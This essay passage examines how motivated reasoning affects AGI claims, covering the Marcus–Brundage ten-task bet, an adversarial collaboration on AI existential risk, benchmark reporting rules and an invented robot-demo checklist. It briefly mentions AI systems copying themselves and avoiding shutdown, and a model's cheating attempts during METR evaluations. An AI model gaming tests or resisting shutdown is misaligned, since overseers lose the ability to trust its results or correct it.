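These results may not transfer to AGI. The 743 participants in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) made over 150,000 forecasts about 199 events in two years, so they had many scores to learn from. Forecasters of AGI's arrival have no such scores, and even superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress. Scoring also reduces bias only in the forecasts that people submit, so a commentator can enter careful numbers in a tournament and still tell a television audience that AGI is "just around the corner".

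### A bet with ten tasks

Setting criteria in advance protects the choice of test and the definition of AGI from bias. Axt and To cite a hiring experiment in which gender bias disappeared when people committed to criteria beforehand. Someone who has already said which qualifications matter can't later change them to fit the candidate they prefer. The review recommends committing to criteria that are actually diagnostic, since choosing a bad criterion early doesn't make it better.

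On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI that October, published a criterion for AI and a bet on whether AI would meet it by the end of 2027 (*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage). If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by then, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence for the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

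| | Task | Whose ability it matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters and plot | Ordinary adults |
| 2 | Read new novels and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adults |
| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious fabrications | Ordinary adults |
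| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adults |
| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Experts |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert | Experts |
| 7 | Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people |
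| 8 | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | The most proficient people |
| 10 | Convert arbitrary written mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | The most proficient people |

Developers may adapt a system to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The question is whether a task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. A panel acceptable to both men will decide and has broad discretion. The bet leaves out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so it can't settle whether AI meets a definition of AGI that includes them.

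They later clarified two tasks. Obituaries must match those in the New York Times in length and quality. For task 10, a system must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that a limited amount of extra reading can connect to them. They changed the criterion publicly and by agreement, not in response to a machine's result.

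By December 2026, tasks 4 and 10 are arguably met. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can learn unfamiliar puzzle games, though task 4's "almost any new video game" would include fast 3D games like those SIMA 2 struggled with. For task 10, the AGI Society notes that OpenAI used Astra to formalise its proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also in Lean. But success on two famous problems doesn't show that AI would succeed on 20 papers out of 20.

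Tasks 1, 2, 3 and 5 look close because they require reading and writing that language models already do well, although one invented case would spoil a legal brief. Task 6 is more doubtful. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, which seems too low to count as "reliably".

Even if AI does all of these, it will have done only seven tasks, and Brundage would still need a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. One commenter on the bet thought that tasks 7 to 9 verged on superintelligence and that Marcus had got a good deal. The Riemann proof is the best candidate, but Alpöge says he guided the work, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The result may therefore depend on how the judges interpret "little or no human involvement", and wishful thinking could influence that interpretation as easily as it could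 influence a definition of AGI.

### What a bet reveals about sincerity

The outcome of a bet tests whether a forecast was accurate, not whether the forecaster believed it, but agreeing to the bet is some evidence of belief. If money were all that mattered to Brundage, he should have accepted these odds only if he thought he had at least a 91 per cent chance of winning (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave him a 17 per cent chance. If he had privately agreed with them, he would have expected to lose about $16,000 on average.

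The odds reveal much less about Marcus's beliefs. Anyone who thought Brundage's chance was below 91 per cent would have wanted Marcus's side of the bet, even someone who thought Brundage would probably win. A note added to the bet warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

The bet is also a weaker test of sincerity than its stakes suggest. Both men promised to donate their own stake regardless of who wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charity. If a bet attracts publicity worth more than the stake, someone might take it without believing he will win. For example, an executive who raises $50 million by promising AGI in five years could afford to lose a $100,000 bet on it.

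Refusing a bet shows even less. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus challenged him to bet, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk didn't accept, and in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus took this as a sign that the prediction was weak. But $10 million is trivial to Musk, so he might have ignored the offer even if he was sure of winning.

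Financial incentives do not reliably improve reasoning, and someone who misreads the evidence in good faith will still bet on that misreading. In *Reducing the causal illusion*, payments did not stop people from seeing a causal link that wasn't there, whether the researchers offered the money before people gathered evidence or just before they gave their judgement.

### When opponents work together

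In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work on a question together. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The study defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts.

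For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since GPT-4, not because of anything the sceptics had argued.

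The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. People argue most about economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, but these were not strong cruxes.

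Nor did the groups disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. The median probabilities were 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent in the concerned group. They disagreed about four later questions:

- how long AI would take to go far beyond human abilities in every field
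- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such worldviews, or even motivated reasoning, may matter more than explicit arguments, but the project could not separate these influences. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a strong crux for both groups, which could reflect loyalty or a sensible way to learn from people they trust.

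Two groups can converge on a wrong answer, so the small shift does not mean the project failed. *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Scientists who have tried adversarial collaboration in other fields also rarely give up their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey in which about 34 per cent of respondents said beliefs had changed, 24 per cent said they had not and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

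Adversarial collaboration is the best safeguard against a biased choice of test, because each side can reject a question that favours the other. It can be weakened if the organiser chooses opponents who are easy to refute, or if participants agree only to questions that threaten neither side. The project on AI risk was about catastrophe, so it offers little direct evidence on how people would respond to a disputed claim that AGI has arrived.

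### Rules for running and reporting tests

Testing rules can limit the effect of motivated reasoning even if people remain biased. A private test set keeps developers from training on the exact questions, but they can still train on close imitations. An independent tester has less reason than the developer to look for bugs only after a bad score. But independent testers usually need the developer's permission to use an unreleased model, which may make them hesitate to publish bad results.

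A rule requiring results for every configuration prevents a company from showing only its best one. ARC Prize published Astra's scores and costs at all six levels of reasoning effort, under both of its harnesses. The twelve runs on the private games cost about $360,000. That cost helps explain why ARC Prize ran each setting only once, and few university laboratories could afford these runs. A company can still evade the rule by testing versions privately and submitting only the best one, so the rule should also cover attempts made before the official test.

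A log of changed figures would list the old number, the new one, the date and the reason. After OpenAI revised its launch results for Astra, outsiders had to compare archived copies of a web page to see what had changed. With a log, readers could see whether nearly all of a company's corrections favored the company, though a log would not stop it from correcting only the errors that made its results look worse.

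Blind grading keeps the grader from knowing which system produced a result, as in Toyota's robot trials. Researchers can also blind the analysis by hiding the results until they have settled their methods. A team that repeated published social-science experiments recommends this in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster...*, so that the original researchers can assess the new data and analysis without knowing whether the results support their finding. METR could have done something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol by asking staff to decide how to treat cheating attempts before anyone calculated the three time horizons. Blinding can fail if graders recognise a model by its style, and it can't make up for a badly chosen task.

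### A worked checklist

The following example is invented. A company announces that its household robot passed nine of ten demonstrations and calls this a step toward AGI. A reader writes to the company with questions, and the company answers.

1. **Who chose the jobs?** The company did, from jobs it had trained the robot to do. A robot that can do nothing else might have done just as well.
2. **What counted as a pass?** Nobody had written a rule. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* shows what one could look like. A robot has to take dishes out of an ordinary dishwasher and stack them in a cabinet, breaking none and taking less than 120 per cent of the average human time.
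3. **Are these all the attempts?** The company ran four sets of ten and published the best.
4. **Who controlled the robot, and who graded it?** It worked alone, but its own engineers graded it. Someone outside the company could regrade the full recordings.
5. **What does the company mean by AGI?** It doesn't say, so nobody can tell what would count as a step.
6. **Would the reader trust the same test if the robot had failed nine times?** If he would have called the jobs unrepresentative then, he should say so now.

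The reader can estimate how much the answers to questions 1 and 3 matter. Suppose he starts with a 20 per cent chance that the robot is a general household robot, one that can do most jobs in most homes. He assumes that a general robot would succeed nine times in ten, and that a narrow robot would succeed nine times in ten on jobs it had trained for and seven times in ten on unfamiliar jobs.

| What the reader learns about the nine passes | Likelihood ratio | New probability, from 20% |
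|---|---|---|
| The jobs were unfamiliar, and this was the only set | 3.2 | 44% |
| The jobs were unfamiliar, and this was the best of four sets | 0.48 | 11% |
| The robot had trained for the jobs | 1 | 20% |

In the second row, the published success counts against the robot, because a robot that succeeds nine times in ten would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one perfect set in four, and this one had none. The third row applies to the company's case. Training for the jobs makes the two kinds of robot equally likely to succeed, however many sets the company ran, so the reader should stay at 20 per cent.

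He could then ask for a better test, in which an outsider draws ten jobs at random from a long list, has the robot attempt them in a home the company has never seen, and publishes every result. If a general robot had a 50 per cent chance of passing nine or more and a narrow one had a 2 per cent chance, a pass would raise his estimate from 20 to 86 per cent. That estimate would still cover only whether the robot can do housework. The company would have to define AGI before anyone could work out how much closer the robot had brought it.
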